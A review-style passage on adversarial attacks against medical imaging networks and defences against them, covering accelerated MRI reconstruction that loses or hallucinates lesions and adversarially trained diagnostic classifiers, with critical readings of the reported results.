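The networks described so far receive a finished scan and outline or classify something in it. In accelerated MRI, a network helps produce the scan itself. If the network leaves out a small tear in the knee, the radiologist cannot see it, and the rest of the image may look good.

### How a network completes a scan

An MRI scanner measures k-space line by line, so a detailed scan takes a long time. Accelerated MRI skips most of the lines. At 4× acceleration the scanner measures about a quarter of them, and at 8× about an eighth. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, write the measurement as

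$$y = Ax + n$$

where x is the true image, n is noise, and A combines the Fourier transform, the sensitivity of the receiver coils and a mask that deletes the skipped lines. With so many lines missing, very different images can fit the same measurements almost equally well.

The simplest reconstruction fills the unmeasured lines with zeros and inverts the Fourier transform. If a scanner with one coil measures every fourth line, the zero-filled image consists of four overlapping copies of the knee, spaced a quarter of the picture apart and each at a quarter of the true brightness. A small bright lesion becomes four faint spots, and the reconstruction method has to determine which one is in the right place.

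Classical compressed sensing chooses an image that fits the measurements and also has a simple description, usually one built from few wavelets (small wave-like patterns). A neural network instead learns from fully sampled scans what images tend to look like. A U-Net can turn the zero-filled image into a clean one in a single pass. An unrolled network repeats two operations for a fixed number of rounds:

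$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta_t A^{T}(Ax_t - y) + \text{CNN}_t(x_t)$$

The middle term pulls the image back towards the measured data, with step size η. The last term is a small network that removes noise and aliasing, the overlapping copies. Most of the experiments below use a U-Net or an unrolled network on fastMRI, a public collection of knee and brain scans.

### Lost or only faint?

In *Addressing The False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, Cheng, Calivá and colleagues (2020) studied what they call false-negative features, small structures that are visible in the fully sampled image but disappear from the reconstruction. They were concerned because the best networks in the 2019 fastMRI challenge had missed some small abnormalities, including a tear of the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee.

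They considered two explanations. Skipping lines might destroy all information about the lesion, and then a network could recover it only by guessing from other changes in the knee, however it was trained. Or the information might survive in a weakened form that the network fails to reconstruct because such structures are rare in its training data. Adversarial training can help only in the second case.

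Ordinary training does little to make a network preserve small structures. A 10-pixel lesion takes up about 0.01% of a 320 × 320 image. If the network reconstructs each of those pixels too dark by half the brightness range, the average error over the whole image rises by only 0.00005 of that range. A slight improvement in the background would more than offset this increase.

### Searching for the feature that disappears

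Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, extended the work with lesions that a radiologist had marked. The attack and training go as follows:

1. Draw a random shape of 10 connected pixels somewhere in the central 120 × 120 pixels of a knee image.
2. Add the shape to the fully sampled image, which serves as the target. Undersample the shape in the same way as the scan and add the result to the network's input.
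3. Check that the shape still changes the undersampled input by more than a noise threshold.
4. Reconstruct the image and measure the error only in the shape and a border of 5 pixels around it.
5. Try several random shapes and positions, and keep the one with the largest error. The tests used 11 candidates per image.
6. Update the network on both original and altered scans, with extra weight on the error around the shape.

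Step 2 works because undersampling is linear. If U is the undersampling operation, y the full image and δ′ the added shape, then U(y + δ′) = U(y) + U(δ′). The altered input is therefore what the simulated scanner would have measured if the shape had been in the knee.

The training loss is

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{image}} + \beta\, \text{NMSE}_{\text{feature}}$$

with α = 1 and β = 10. L_image is the usual loss for the whole image. NMSE, the normalised mean squared error, divides the squared error by the squared brightness of the target, here only in the region around the shape.

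The correct output changes with the attack, unlike a classifier's label, because a faithful reconstruction has to contain the added shape. Calivá and colleagues chose the shape's position by random search instead of estimating a gradient from small shifts, because random search had found more damaging features in their earlier study. Random search also made the training about as simple as ordinary data augmentation.

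### Inserted shapes and real lesions

Calivá and colleagues trained a U-Net and I-RIM, a recurrent network that had won the single-coil knee track of the fastMRI challenge. For comparison, they also trained both networks with extra weight on real lesions instead of inserted shapes. They counted an attack as successful if the normalised mean squared error (NMSE) around the inserted shape exceeded 0.25. The last two columns give the average NMSE over 157 boxes the radiologist drew around real abnormalities.

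| Network and training | Attack success, 4× | Attack success, 8× | Lesion error, 4× | Lesion error, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, standard | 88.9% | 93.0% | 0.0521 | 0.0923 |
| U-Net, inserted shapes | 3.4% | 13.4% | 0.0528 | 0.0910 |
| U-Net, real lesions | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.0544 | 0.0885 |
| I-RIM, standard | 10.6% | 91.0% | 0.0465 | 0.0709 |
| I-RIM, inserted shapes | 0.01% | 2.9% | 0.0457 | 0.0711 |
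| I-RIM, real lesions | 17.4% | 92.8% | 0.0423 | 0.0642 |

The training worked extremely well against the kind of feature it used, and overall image quality barely changed. The U-Net's structural similarity to the fully sampled image fell from 0.721 to 0.719 at 4×, and I-RIM's stayed at 0.750. More than 99% of the shapes also passed the check in step 3. This supports the second explanation, since a network could hardly have learned to recover shapes that had left no trace in its input.

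But almost none of this protection extended to real lesions. Training on inserted shapes changed the lesion error by less than 2% in either direction. Training I-RIM on real lesions lowered that error by about 9% at both accelerations, but the network then lost inserted shapes slightly more often than before. The two kinds of training seem to have taught the networks different things, even though both put extra weight on small regions. Calivá and colleagues conclude that their shapes may not represent real abnormalities well, and suggest using larger shapes or ones based on medical knowledge. They had already allowed shapes of up to 1,000 pixels when training I-RIM, so larger shapes alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The U-Net's training didn't converge with that range, so they had to keep its shapes at 10 pixels.

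The failures carried over between networks much more easily. When Cheng and colleagues gave I-RIM shapes that the U-Net had lost, the attack succeeded 89.48% of the time. They presumably did this at 8×, because even a direct attack on I-RIM at 4× succeeded in only 10.6% of cases in the later study. Some shapes therefore seem to be hard for both networks despite their different architectures.

### What the 4.8% refers to

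The detailed results in the paper by Calivá and colleagues point to a much smaller effect than its abstract may suggest. The abstract mentions a reduction in "the rate of false negative features (4.8%)", which a reader could take to mean that the training prevented the loss of 4.8% of all lesions.

To check whether lesions were still recognisable, Calivá and colleagues trained a classifier to tell image patches with abnormalities from those without, and ran it on the reconstructions. On 32 × 32 patches at 4× acceleration, it found 89.74% of the abnormal patches after standard U-Net reconstruction and 90.23% after training on inserted shapes. The share it missed fell from 10.26% to 9.77%, a relative reduction of 4.8%.

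About half of the 2,552 test patches contained an abnormality, so the difference amounts to roughly six patches. The patches came from a window that moved two pixels at a time, so neighbouring patches were almost identical and all six could belong to one or two lesions. The difference between the classifications was not statistically significant.

The gain also depended on the network. The share of missed patches fell for the U-Net in all four combinations of patch size and acceleration, but it rose for I-RIM in all four, for example from 5.50% to 5.91% on the small patches at 4× acceleration.

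Counting missed patches is an awkward way to measure how well a reconstruction preserves lesions. The classifier found only 86.12% of abnormal patches in the fully sampled images, fewer than in the 4× reconstructions from either network. I-RIM raised that share to 94.50%, but the share of normal patches that the classifier correctly labelled normal fell from 65.90% to 52.31%. The classifier was flagging more patches as abnormal, which may explain some of the apparent improvement in preserving lesions. The radiologist who looked at the reconstructions directly saw only slight improvements.

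### Noise in k-space and a slightly turned knee

Inserting shapes tests whether a network reproduces something that is in the measurements. A network can also fail when small disturbances change the measurements of an ordinary knee. Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, using a U-Net and E2E-VarNet, an unrolled network, at 4× and 8× acceleration. They used smaller versions of both networks because they had limited computing power.

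The first attack added noise to the k-space data. It used ten steps of PGD to search for the noise that most changed the region around an annotated abnormality. In each coil, the L2 norm of the noise was limited to 2.5% of the signal's, roughly the scale of the thermal noise measured in the scans.

The second attack rotated the knee image by up to 5° before the simulated scanner skipped lines, then rotated the reconstruction back and compared it with the original. The angle was the only parameter, so the search covered the whole range in steps of 0.1°.

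Both the noise and the rotation attacks could change the apparent diagnosis. In one knee with a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament, 2% noise at 8× acceleration made the ligament look acutely injured in the U-Net's reconstruction and like an old tear in E2E-VarNet's. In another knee, the noise made a ruptured ligament look more uniform, so a radiologist could have missed the rupture. A rotation of −4.9° blurred a sprained ligament enough to suggest a tear. E2E-VarNet's reconstructions were better throughout, but quality fell at a similar rate in both networks as the attacks grew stronger. The similar rate surprised Morshuis and colleagues because E2E-VarNet, an unrolled network, repeatedly checks its image against the measurements.

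The rotation result is more worrying for everyday practice than the noise result. A patient's knee can easily lie a few degrees off, and quality dropped over a range of angles. Random noise of the same strength would rarely form the harmful pattern that the search found. Morshuis and colleagues say similar noise could plausibly occur, but they don't report how often random noise of that strength damages the same regions.

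Neither group tested whether training on inserted shapes protects against these attacks, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. This training rewards a network for reproducing any small, faint structure in its input, whereas resisting noise requires ignoring faint structures that come from noise. The training might therefore make a network more likely to turn noise into a false lesion. The U-Net showed no sign of this on ordinary scans, where the classifier raised slightly fewer false alarms after the training, but those scans contained no worst-case noise.

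More recent work shows that false lesions are possible. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) searched for k-space changes that would make a network add a short white line to the middle of the image without changing the rest. The search took 150 gradient steps on pretrained U-Net and E2E-VarNet models. The changes were almost invisible in the zero-filled images, where the average normalised error was at most 0.02. The reconstructions changed much more, often well beyond the line. On brain scans, the average structural similarity between reconstructions with and without the attack was 0.68 for the U-Net and 0.98 for E2E-VarNet.

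They also tried to detect the attack by comparing each network's image with one from a classical method, but the usual quality measures couldn't separate attacked scans from clean ones. They proposed using their attack for adversarial training but didn't train a network with it.

### Training on pixel changes and transformations

In *On the Robustness of deep learning-based MRI Reconstruction to image transformations*, Jia, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained a network against one kind of disturbance and tested it on another. They used MoDL, an unrolled network, on 15-coil knee scans. The pixel attack applied PGD to the zero-filled image with an L∞ budget of 0.03/255, nominally more than 250 times smaller than the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

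The other disturbances were random spatial transformations that rotated the image by 180°, cut out a patch (cutout), or replaced a patch with part of another image (cutmix). The joint training adds transformed images to the dataset and, much like TRADES, penalises any difference between the reconstructions of an image with and without the pixel attack. The table gives NMSE, where lower is better, with structural similarity in brackets.

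| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0013 (0.944) | 0.4952 (0.439) | 0.6824 (0.758) |
| Pixel attack | 0.0027 (0.896) | 0.0052 (0.822) | 0.1294 (0.793) |
| Pixel attack + cutout | 0.0027 (0.894) | 0.0056 (0.822) | 0.0562 (0.835) |
| Pixel attack + cutmix | 0.0027 (0.892) | 0.0058 (0.812) | 0.0641 (0.825) |
| Pixel attack + rotation | 0.0041 (0.891) | 0.0075 (0.757) | 0.0231 (0.805) |
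| Pixel attack + all three | 0.0030 (0.892) | 0.0060 (0.814) | 0.0205 (0.837) |

Pixel training cut the NMSE on transformed images by 81%, even though it used no such images. Jia and colleagues still describe it as insufficient against transformations. Adding all three transformations to the training removed most of the remaining error and barely reduced robustness to the pixel attack. The two kinds of robustness were therefore compatible here, although theorists have proved that robustness to noise and to translation can conflict in some settings.

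Jia and colleagues didn't train a network on transformations alone, so the table can't show whether transformations would protect against the pixel attack, or how much of the joint result depends on adversarial training. The joint method also uses a different loss from plain pixel training, which may account for part of its advantage.

Both methods also made clean reconstructions worse. NMSE more than doubled, and structural similarity fell by about 0.05. Jia and colleagues call this drop slight, but it may not be for a radiologist reading the image, and they didn't check whether the reconstructions preserved small lesions.

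These results don't settle the problem of the turned knee either. Jia and colleagues rotated the zero-filled image after the scanner had skipped its lines, so the aliasing turned with the anatomy. When a patient turns, the scanner still skips lines in the same direction, so the aliasing falls differently across the knee. Morshuis and colleagues simulated that case, with much smaller angles, but didn't train a network for it.

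### Are learned methods more fragile than classical ones?

Studies disagree about whether classical reconstruction is more stable than deep learning, and so about whether hospitals could avoid these failures by returning to it. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) describe how the dispute began in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*. Antun and colleagues reported in 2020 that small, targeted changes to the measurements could ruin the output of neural networks but hardly affected classical sparse reconstruction, and concluded that deep learning was typically unstable for this task. Genzel and colleagues then attacked a classical method, total variation minimisation, and found it less robust than the learned methods.

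Darestani and colleagues saw a flaw in the original comparison. Antun and colleagues had computed their attacks only against the networks and then reused them on the classical method, so they did not test the classical method against attacks designed for it.

They therefore attacked four methods separately on 10 knee images at 4× acceleration: a U-Net, E2E-VarNet, classical sparse reconstruction, and ConvDecoder, a network that fits itself to each scan without any training data. Every method lost quality under the attack designed for it. Attacks designed for the U-Net affected the classical method only mildly, as Antun and colleagues had found, but attacks designed for the classical method also affected the U-Net only mildly.

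This explains how the two sides could reach opposite conclusions from sound measurements. It doesn't establish which method is more robust, because the search can fail to find the worst case and may do so more often for one method than another. Darestani and colleagues make this point and decline to rank the methods by their adversarial results.

They also compared the four methods without an attacker. When they moved from fastMRI knees to knees scanned with a different technique, or from knees to brains, all four lost a similar amount of quality. This was surprising because the classical method learns only a few settings from the training scans. On 22 images with real abnormalities, E2E-VarNet reproduced the abnormal regions best and the classical method worst, the same order as for overall image quality.

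This last result is compatible with Calivá and colleagues' concern that good overall quality can hide lost lesions. When very different methods are compared, one with better overall quality is likely to preserve small structures better too. But quality scores can still miss a large difference between versions of the same network. Training the U-Net on inserted shapes cut the share of such shapes it lost from 89% to 3% at 4× acceleration, while its structural similarity barely changed.

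Any method that can recover a lesion barely present in the measured data is unstable. Suppose a lesion changes the image by 10 units but the measured part of k-space by only 0.1. A method that reconstructs the knee correctly both with and without the lesion must turn a difference of 0.1 in the data into a difference of 10 in the image. A disturbance of 0.1 in the data, with the right pattern, can then add or remove the lesion. A method that didn't respond to such small differences would avoid this problem but always miss the lesion. Buğday and colleagues cite related theorems that link better performance to a higher probability of hallucination.

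The dispute remains open. Buğday and colleagues think the literature leans towards stable classical methods, partly because of mathematical guarantees, but they acknowledge that there is no consensus. Their experiment doesn't settle it, because they used classical reconstruction as a reference and didn't attack it. The results of Darestani and colleagues are the better guide for a hospital choosing between the methods, and they give no good reason to accept the classical method's poorer images for the sake of robustness. However, those results come from few scans and don't show that the learned methods are safe.

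### Random noise and diffusion models as defences

Searching for the worst case at every training step is slow. Randomised smoothing uses random noise instead. It adds noise to several copies of the input and averages the network's outputs, which makes the result less sensitive to any one small change. *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (2023) reports that smoothing a whole reconstruction network in this way is ineffective. SMUG instead builds the smoothing into the unrolled network's structure.

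According to the paper, this made reconstruction more robust to random and worst-case noise, and to changes in the sampling rate and the number of unrolling rounds. That is encouraging evidence that the protection transfers, because changing how many lines the scanner measures is different from adding noise. However, averaging could still blur away a small lesion, and a good average score would not reveal the loss.

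*Robust Physics-based Deep MRI Reconstruction Via Diffusion Purification* (2023) describes a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean the input before MoDL reconstructs it. A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images in many small steps. Purification first adds noise to the attacked image, which makes it harder to distinguish from a clean one, and then the diffusion model removes the noise. The researchers used an adaptive attack that targeted MoDL and the purifier together.

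A purifier has the same problem as a reconstruction network. Enough added noise to hide an attacker's pattern may also hide a faint lesion, and the diffusion model then has to fill the gap based on the knee images it was trained on. Measuring only its robustness to noise would not show whether it keeps rare lesions, so it would be useful to test it on the inserted shapes of Calivá and colleagues as well.

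## Diagnostic classifiers trained against pixel noise

A diagnostic classifier takes a finished image and names a disease or grades how advanced it is. Many groups that adversarially train such classifiers use attacks developed for photograph recognition, so the networks train on pixel noise that no scanner would produce. Resistance to this noise is of little use to a hospital unless that resistance transfers to other attacks, or to the blur, grain and poor contrast of ordinary bad images.

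### Other attacks within the same limit

The survey by Dong and colleagues includes a benchmark of how well PGD training protects against other attacks. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, at an L∞ budget of 8/255 on two tasks: grading diabetic damage in retinal photographs (four grades) and sorting skin lesions into three types. They then attacked each model with several methods under the same budget. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

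| Attack at 8/255 | Retina, undefended | Retina, PGD-trained | Skin, undefended | Skin, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 |
| FGSM | 20.4 | 35.8 | 8.0 | 25.5 |
| PGD | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 22.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0 | 27.9 | 0.4 | 22.7 |
| AutoAttack | 0.0 | 28.3 | 0.1 | 20.9 |
| Square Attack | 0.0 | 29.2 | 0.5 | 23.5 |

The protection extended almost completely to the other attacks, none of which lowered accuracy more than about two points below the PGD result. The models also resisted Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so their robustness didn't come simply from making gradient-based attacks less effective.

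But the remaining accuracy is low. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on the four equally common retinal grades and 33% on the three skin lesion types, so at the full budget the retinal model is barely better than guessing and the skin model is worse. Training helps more against smaller attacks. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, the trained models scored 45.8% on retinas and 47.9% on skin, compared with 6.7% and 8.5% for the undefended models. Network size also matters. On the retinal task at 8/255, a large Wide-ResNet given the same training scored 41.5% under AutoAttack, and the small MobileNetV2 scored 24.2%.

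Researchers at Yale trained classifiers to recognise cancer in CT scans of lung nodules, mammograms of breast lesions and MRI scans of brain lesions. Each training batch was half ordinary images and half PGD images.

| Images | Clean accuracy, undefended | Largest loss under PGD | Largest gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.4% | 49.8 points | 42.9 points |
| Mammography | 76.4% | 52.9 points | 35.7 points |
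| Brain MRI | 93.6% | 87.3 points | 73.2 points |

The last column gives the largest gain against any of the attacks tested, and the gains shrank as the attacks grew stronger. If the perturbation budget used in training was too small, the network gained little protection. If it was too large, the network failed to learn and did badly even on clean images.

This is weaker evidence of transfer than Dong and colleagues' benchmark, because the Yale group tested only FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which all follow the gradient of the loss under the same L∞ limit. The basic iterative method is a many-step version of FGSM and differs little from PGD.

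### From a one-step attack to an L2 attack

An L2 attack is a harder test of a model trained under an L∞ limit. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, on a network that helps hospitals choose the radiation dose for CT. The network is a model observer, which stands in for a human reader and judges whether a faint object is visible at a given dose. It gives a confidence score from 0 to 3 and the object's position.

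The 30,000 images show a plastic test block with cylindrical inserts 3 to 7 mm wide, scanned at eight dose settings. The study included no patients, so the results may not carry over to real anatomy.

Balli and colleagues trained the network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, computing the attack afresh during training. They then used the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, which searches for the smallest change η that alters the network's answer:

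$$\min_{\eta}\; \|\eta\|_2^2 + c\, g(x+\eta)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive as long as the network still gives the original answer, and the constant c sets their relative weight. The attack takes many steps and has no fixed limit on the size of the change.

Before adversarial training, the attack changed the confidence score in 52.3% of cases. Training on FGSM attacks against the score cut this to 7.3%. When Balli and colleagues also trained against attacks on the position, the rate was 12.5%, so the additional training seems to have slightly weakened the protection.

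Training only against attacks on the score also made the predicted position harder to attack with FGSM, for ε between 0.001 and 0.1. This is plausible because both outputs depend on the same early layers. The network's ability to detect and locate the inserts in clean images didn't change significantly.

These results are better than early work on FGSM would suggest, since Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training at large ε gave no resistance to PGD. But the improvement may be overstated. A search with no limit on the size of the change should almost always succeed against an undefended network, and FGSM fooled this one up to 75% of the time. The Carlini-Wagner search succeeded only 52.3% of the time, which suggests that it often ended without finding a change that would have worked. It may have done so even more often after training. Balli and colleagues attribute the lower rate to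 the attack's preference for small changes, but they didn't run PGD or a gradient-free attack to check.

The training also protected only against small perturbations. FGSM almost never changed the trained network's score at ε up to 0.01, but did so about 60% of the time at ε near 0.1.

In a preliminary experiment, Balli and colleagues prepared attack images in advance, retrained the network on them, then prepared new images against the retrained network and repeated the process. This did not make the network more robust. Computing the attack against the current weights at every step, as the standard training loop does, seems to have been essential.

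### One pattern for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a classifier's output on most images. It is more practical for an attacker than PGD, which needs a new search for each image. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) computed such patterns for classifiers that recognise retinal disease in optical coherence tomography (OCT, which uses light to image cross-sections of the retina), pneumonia in chest X-rays, and seven types of skin lesion.

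The search starts with a blank pattern and goes through the training images in random order. For each image, it adds a small FGSM step to the pattern while keeping the pattern's L2 norm below a limit. The limit was 6% of an average image's norm for OCT and 4% for the other two tasks, which made the patterns almost invisible.

The defence consisted of five rounds of retraining:

1. Compute ten universal patterns against the current network.
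2. Add one of the ten, chosen at random, to each image in half of the training set.
3. Train the network for five more passes through the data.
4. Compute a new pattern against the retrained network and measure how often it changes the answer on test images.

Step 4 makes this an adaptive test. The table shows the fooling rate, the share of test images on which the network's answer changes.

| Images | Random pattern, undefended | Universal pattern, undefended | Universal pattern, retrained |
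|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal OCT | 1.0% | 70.2% | 13.1% |
| Chest X-ray | 2.4% | 81.7% | 46.7% |
| Skin lesions | 14.1% | 92.2% | 82.1% |

Retraining worked reasonably well for OCT, although the network still misclassified about 40% of the attacked images of healthy retinas. For chest X-rays, the fooling rate makes the result look much better than it is. Half of the test images show pneumonia, so an attack that makes the network call every image normal has a fooling rate of about 50%. Hirano and colleagues report that the retrained network labelled most attacked X-rays as normal, so an attacker could still hide most cases of pneumonia.

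The training hardly helped for skin lesions. After the last round, the new pattern made the network label most images as melanoma, whereas the patterns from the third and fourth rounds had pushed images towards other diagnoses. The network seems to have learned to resist the patterns it had seen, and the search then found another.

The defence did better against targeted patterns, which push every image towards one diagnosis chosen by the attacker. Without the defence, these patterns succeeded about 95% of the time on all three tasks. With it, their success rate fell to the level expected without an attack for OCT and X-rays, and to about 30% for skin lesions, well above the 10% expected. The limit on these patterns was only 2% for X-rays and skin lesions, so the weaker attack may partly explain why the defence did better.

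The failure on skin lesions is striking because the test used the same norm, budget and search method as the training, and only the pattern was new. One likely cause is that the network trained on ten fixed patterns at a time, much like the procedure that failed for Balli and colleagues.

Ordinary PGD training might do better. PGD could produce a universal pattern as one of its changes to an image, so a network that truly withstood every change within the budget would also withstand every universal pattern of that size. A network that withstands universal patterns may still fail against changes tailored to a single image. Hirano and colleagues didn't test a PGD-trained network, so their results show that the retraining they used is weak, but not that adversarial training in general fails against universal patterns.

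### Missing pairs in a retinopathy study

Lal, Rehman and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion*, trained networks on retinal photographs altered in three ways, which should have made a good transfer experiment. They used FGSM, speckle noise and DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the classifier's decision boundary. They call speckle noise an attack, but it is random, so it counts as a corruption here.

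The paper's summary gives the accuracy of each network only on a mixture of original images and the kind of altered image it had trained on: 62% for FGSM, 52% for speckle and 66% for DeepFool. It omits six pairs:

- FGSM training tested on speckle and on DeepFool
- speckle training tested on FGSM and on DeepFool
- DeepFool training tested on FGSM and on speckle

The paper does give more detailed results for these pairs elsewhere, but with only one prediction for each of three grades of disease. The table shows how many of the three predictions were correct.

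| Altered images in training | FGSM test | Speckle test | DeepFool test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FGSM | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Speckle | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepFool | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All three kinds | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each network got all three grades right on the kind of image it had trained on, but made mistakes on other kinds. The speckle-trained network got five of its six predictions on FGSM and DeepFool images wrong. Lal and colleagues write that it classified these images correctly, which contradicts their own results.

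The exact counts deserve little weight because the paper doesn't make clear whether each prediction comes from a single photograph or an average over many, and one changed answer would turn a 2 into a 1. Lal and colleagues also made 6,497 images from 1,000 photographs by flipping and rotating them. If versions of the same photograph ended up in both the training and test sets, this would inflate the scores, and the undefended network's perfect score on original images makes that a real concern. The paper doesn't separately report the adversarially trained networks' accuracy on clean images, so any loss of accuracy from the defence is unknown.

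### Robust and nonrobust features

A feature is a pattern in the image that helps a network choose the right answer. It is robust if it still indicates the right answer after a small worst-case change to the pixels, and nonrobust if such a change can make it indicate a wrong one. The outline of a kidney is a robust feature. A faint texture that is more common in images of one disease may be nonrobust, even if it predicts the disease well.

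This distinction explains why adversarial training can lower clean accuracy. Suppose two diagnoses are equally common, and a lesion's shape indicates the right one in 75% of images while a faint texture does so in 85%. A network that relies on the texture scores 85% on clean images, but an attacker who can rewrite the texture can make it wrong every time. A network that relies on the shape scores 75% with or without the attacker. If blur removes the texture but leaves the shape, the texture-based network's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing, while the shape-based network's accuracy stays at 75%.

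Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested whether medical classifiers use such features. They worked with five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, which they reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Their method comes from a 2019 study of photographs by Ilyas and colleagues:

1. Train a network on the original images.
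2. Take each training image that the network classifies correctly and pick a wrong diagnosis at random.
3. Use 100 steps of PGD, with a limit of 4/255, to change the image until the network gives that wrong diagnosis.
4. Save the altered image with the wrong diagnosis as its label.
5. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The new training set would look to a doctor like ordinary images with random labels. The visible anatomy no longer matches the diagnosis, so the new network can learn only from the faint patterns that PGD added. If these patterns were meaningless, the network would do no better than guessing on the test images.

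It did much better, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue where guessing would give about 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes, it reached 81.62%. So the faint patterns carry diagnostic information, at least in images from the same source as the training data.

The CT study by Balli and colleagues offers some related evidence about what these patterns are. They compared 93 measures of brightness and texture in original and attacked images. Most barely changed, and the overall brightness of the image stayed much the same, but a measure of asymmetry in the grey levels of neighbouring pixels rose by about 35% when FGSM succeeded in changing the confidence score.

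There is also evidence that adversarial training makes networks rely on features that doctors recognise. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) asked six radiologists to rate saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's loss. The scale ran from 0 (unrelated to the disease) to 5 (pointing clearly to it). On chest X-rays, the average score was 0.57 for ordinary training and 2.20 for standard adversarial training.

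In a smaller comparison, one radiologist scored how well the networks' maps matched the disease. Training on random pixel noise produced scores of 1.14 and 1.35, depending on the strength of the noise, while adversarial training produced 2.14. Searching for worst-case noise therefore seems to matter. But a score just above 2 still means a doubtful match, so even the adversarially trained networks hardly use an X-ray the way a radiologist does.

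### Accuracy on corrupted images

If ordinary classifiers depend on fragile texture, adversarial training might also help with random noise and blur. Mouton and colleagues tested this on MedMNIST-C, which adds simulated corruptions such as Gaussian noise, blur, contrast changes and JPEG compression to the same datasets. They trained the classifiers with TRADES, using a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for PathMNIST and for OctMNIST, a set of retinal OCT scans.

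| Dataset and training | Clean | Corrupted, average | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.55 | 24.89 | about 0 |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.08 | 45.78 | 57.45 |
| OctMNIST, ordinary | 82.90 | 27.72 | about 0 |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.60 | 60.90 | 59.00 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points across the datasets, and on most datasets it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. The network had not trained on any of these corruptions, so the gains are among the clearest evidence that protection against pixel attacks can extend to ordinary image faults.

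The adversarially trained PathMNIST network did worse on random corruptions than under AutoAttack, even though nobody had chosen the corruptions to fool it. Blur and contrast changes can alter pixels by much more than 4/255, and they may also damage the robust features.

On PneumoniaMNIST, unlike on the other datasets, adversarial training didn't give the best result on corrupted images, and the network that had learned only nonrobust features also did well on them. A pattern that an attacker can easily reverse may still survive random noise, because the noise isn't aimed at it. "Nonrobust" means sensitive to a worst-case change, which is only loosely related to being sensitive to blur or compression.

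Mouton and colleagues report only averages over all the corruptions, so there could be an unreported loss on one type, like the loss on spikes in the heart MRI experiments. Noise, blur and contrast changes affect different spatial frequencies in an image, so there is no strong reason to expect the same gain on each.

A large hidden loss is unlikely for OctMNIST. The dataset has four classes, so guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 25%, and the undefended network averaged only 27.72%. Unless it did much worse than guessing on some corruptions, it must have been close to guessing on nearly all of them, so it had little accuracy to lose. PathMNIST is less clear, because the undefended network's average of 24.89% is well above the 11% expected from guessing. The network might have done well on one or two corruptions and failed on the rest, and adversarial training might have lowered its accuracy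 on the ones it did well on.

The study also does not compare its networks with ones trained on the corruptions themselves. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that such training could narrow the gap. It would be the obvious alternative for a hospital that expects blur and noise but no attacker, especially since it needs much less computation than adversarial training.

Finally, the images were only 32 × 32 pixels. At that size, many of the fine details a radiologist would use are lost, so the balance between robust and nonrobust features could be different at full resolution. The corruptions were also simulated, and Mouton and colleagues didn't test images from another hospital.

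### Can separate normalisation save clean accuracy?

The loss of clean accuracy is the main practical objection to adversarial training. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes this loss as usual for such methods, but it doesn't always occur. In the benchmark of Dong and colleagues, a classifier for 14 chest diseases had a clean AUC of 71.0% after ordinary training and 71.4% after PGD training at 8/255. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks diseased images above healthy ones, and guessing gives 50%. But the PGD-trained network was still unreliable under attack, with an AUC of only 35.5% under PGD at the same budget.

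Han and colleagues claim that changing the network's architecture can remove the loss. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which adjust the mean and spread of each internal feature using statistics from the current batch of images. Attacked images have different statistics from clean ones, so if both pass through the same layers, the adjustment may suit neither well.

Dual batch normalisation gives the network two sets of these layers, one for clean images and the other for attacked ones. All other weights are shared. The training problem is

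$$\min_{\theta,\gamma,\gamma'}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,\gamma;\,x,y)+\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\gamma';\,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

where θ stands for the shared weights, γ for the normalisation settings used on clean images, and γ′ for those used on attacked images. Han and colleagues used ten-step PGD with ε = 0.005, or about 1.3/255, which is much weaker than the 8/255 in the benchmark.

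They tested the method on knee MRI, lung CT and chest X-rays. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy fell clearly on the knee and lung datasets, which contain only a few thousand images each. It fell less on the 191,027 chest X-rays. With dual normalisation, accuracy did not differ significantly from that of an ordinary network on any of the three datasets.

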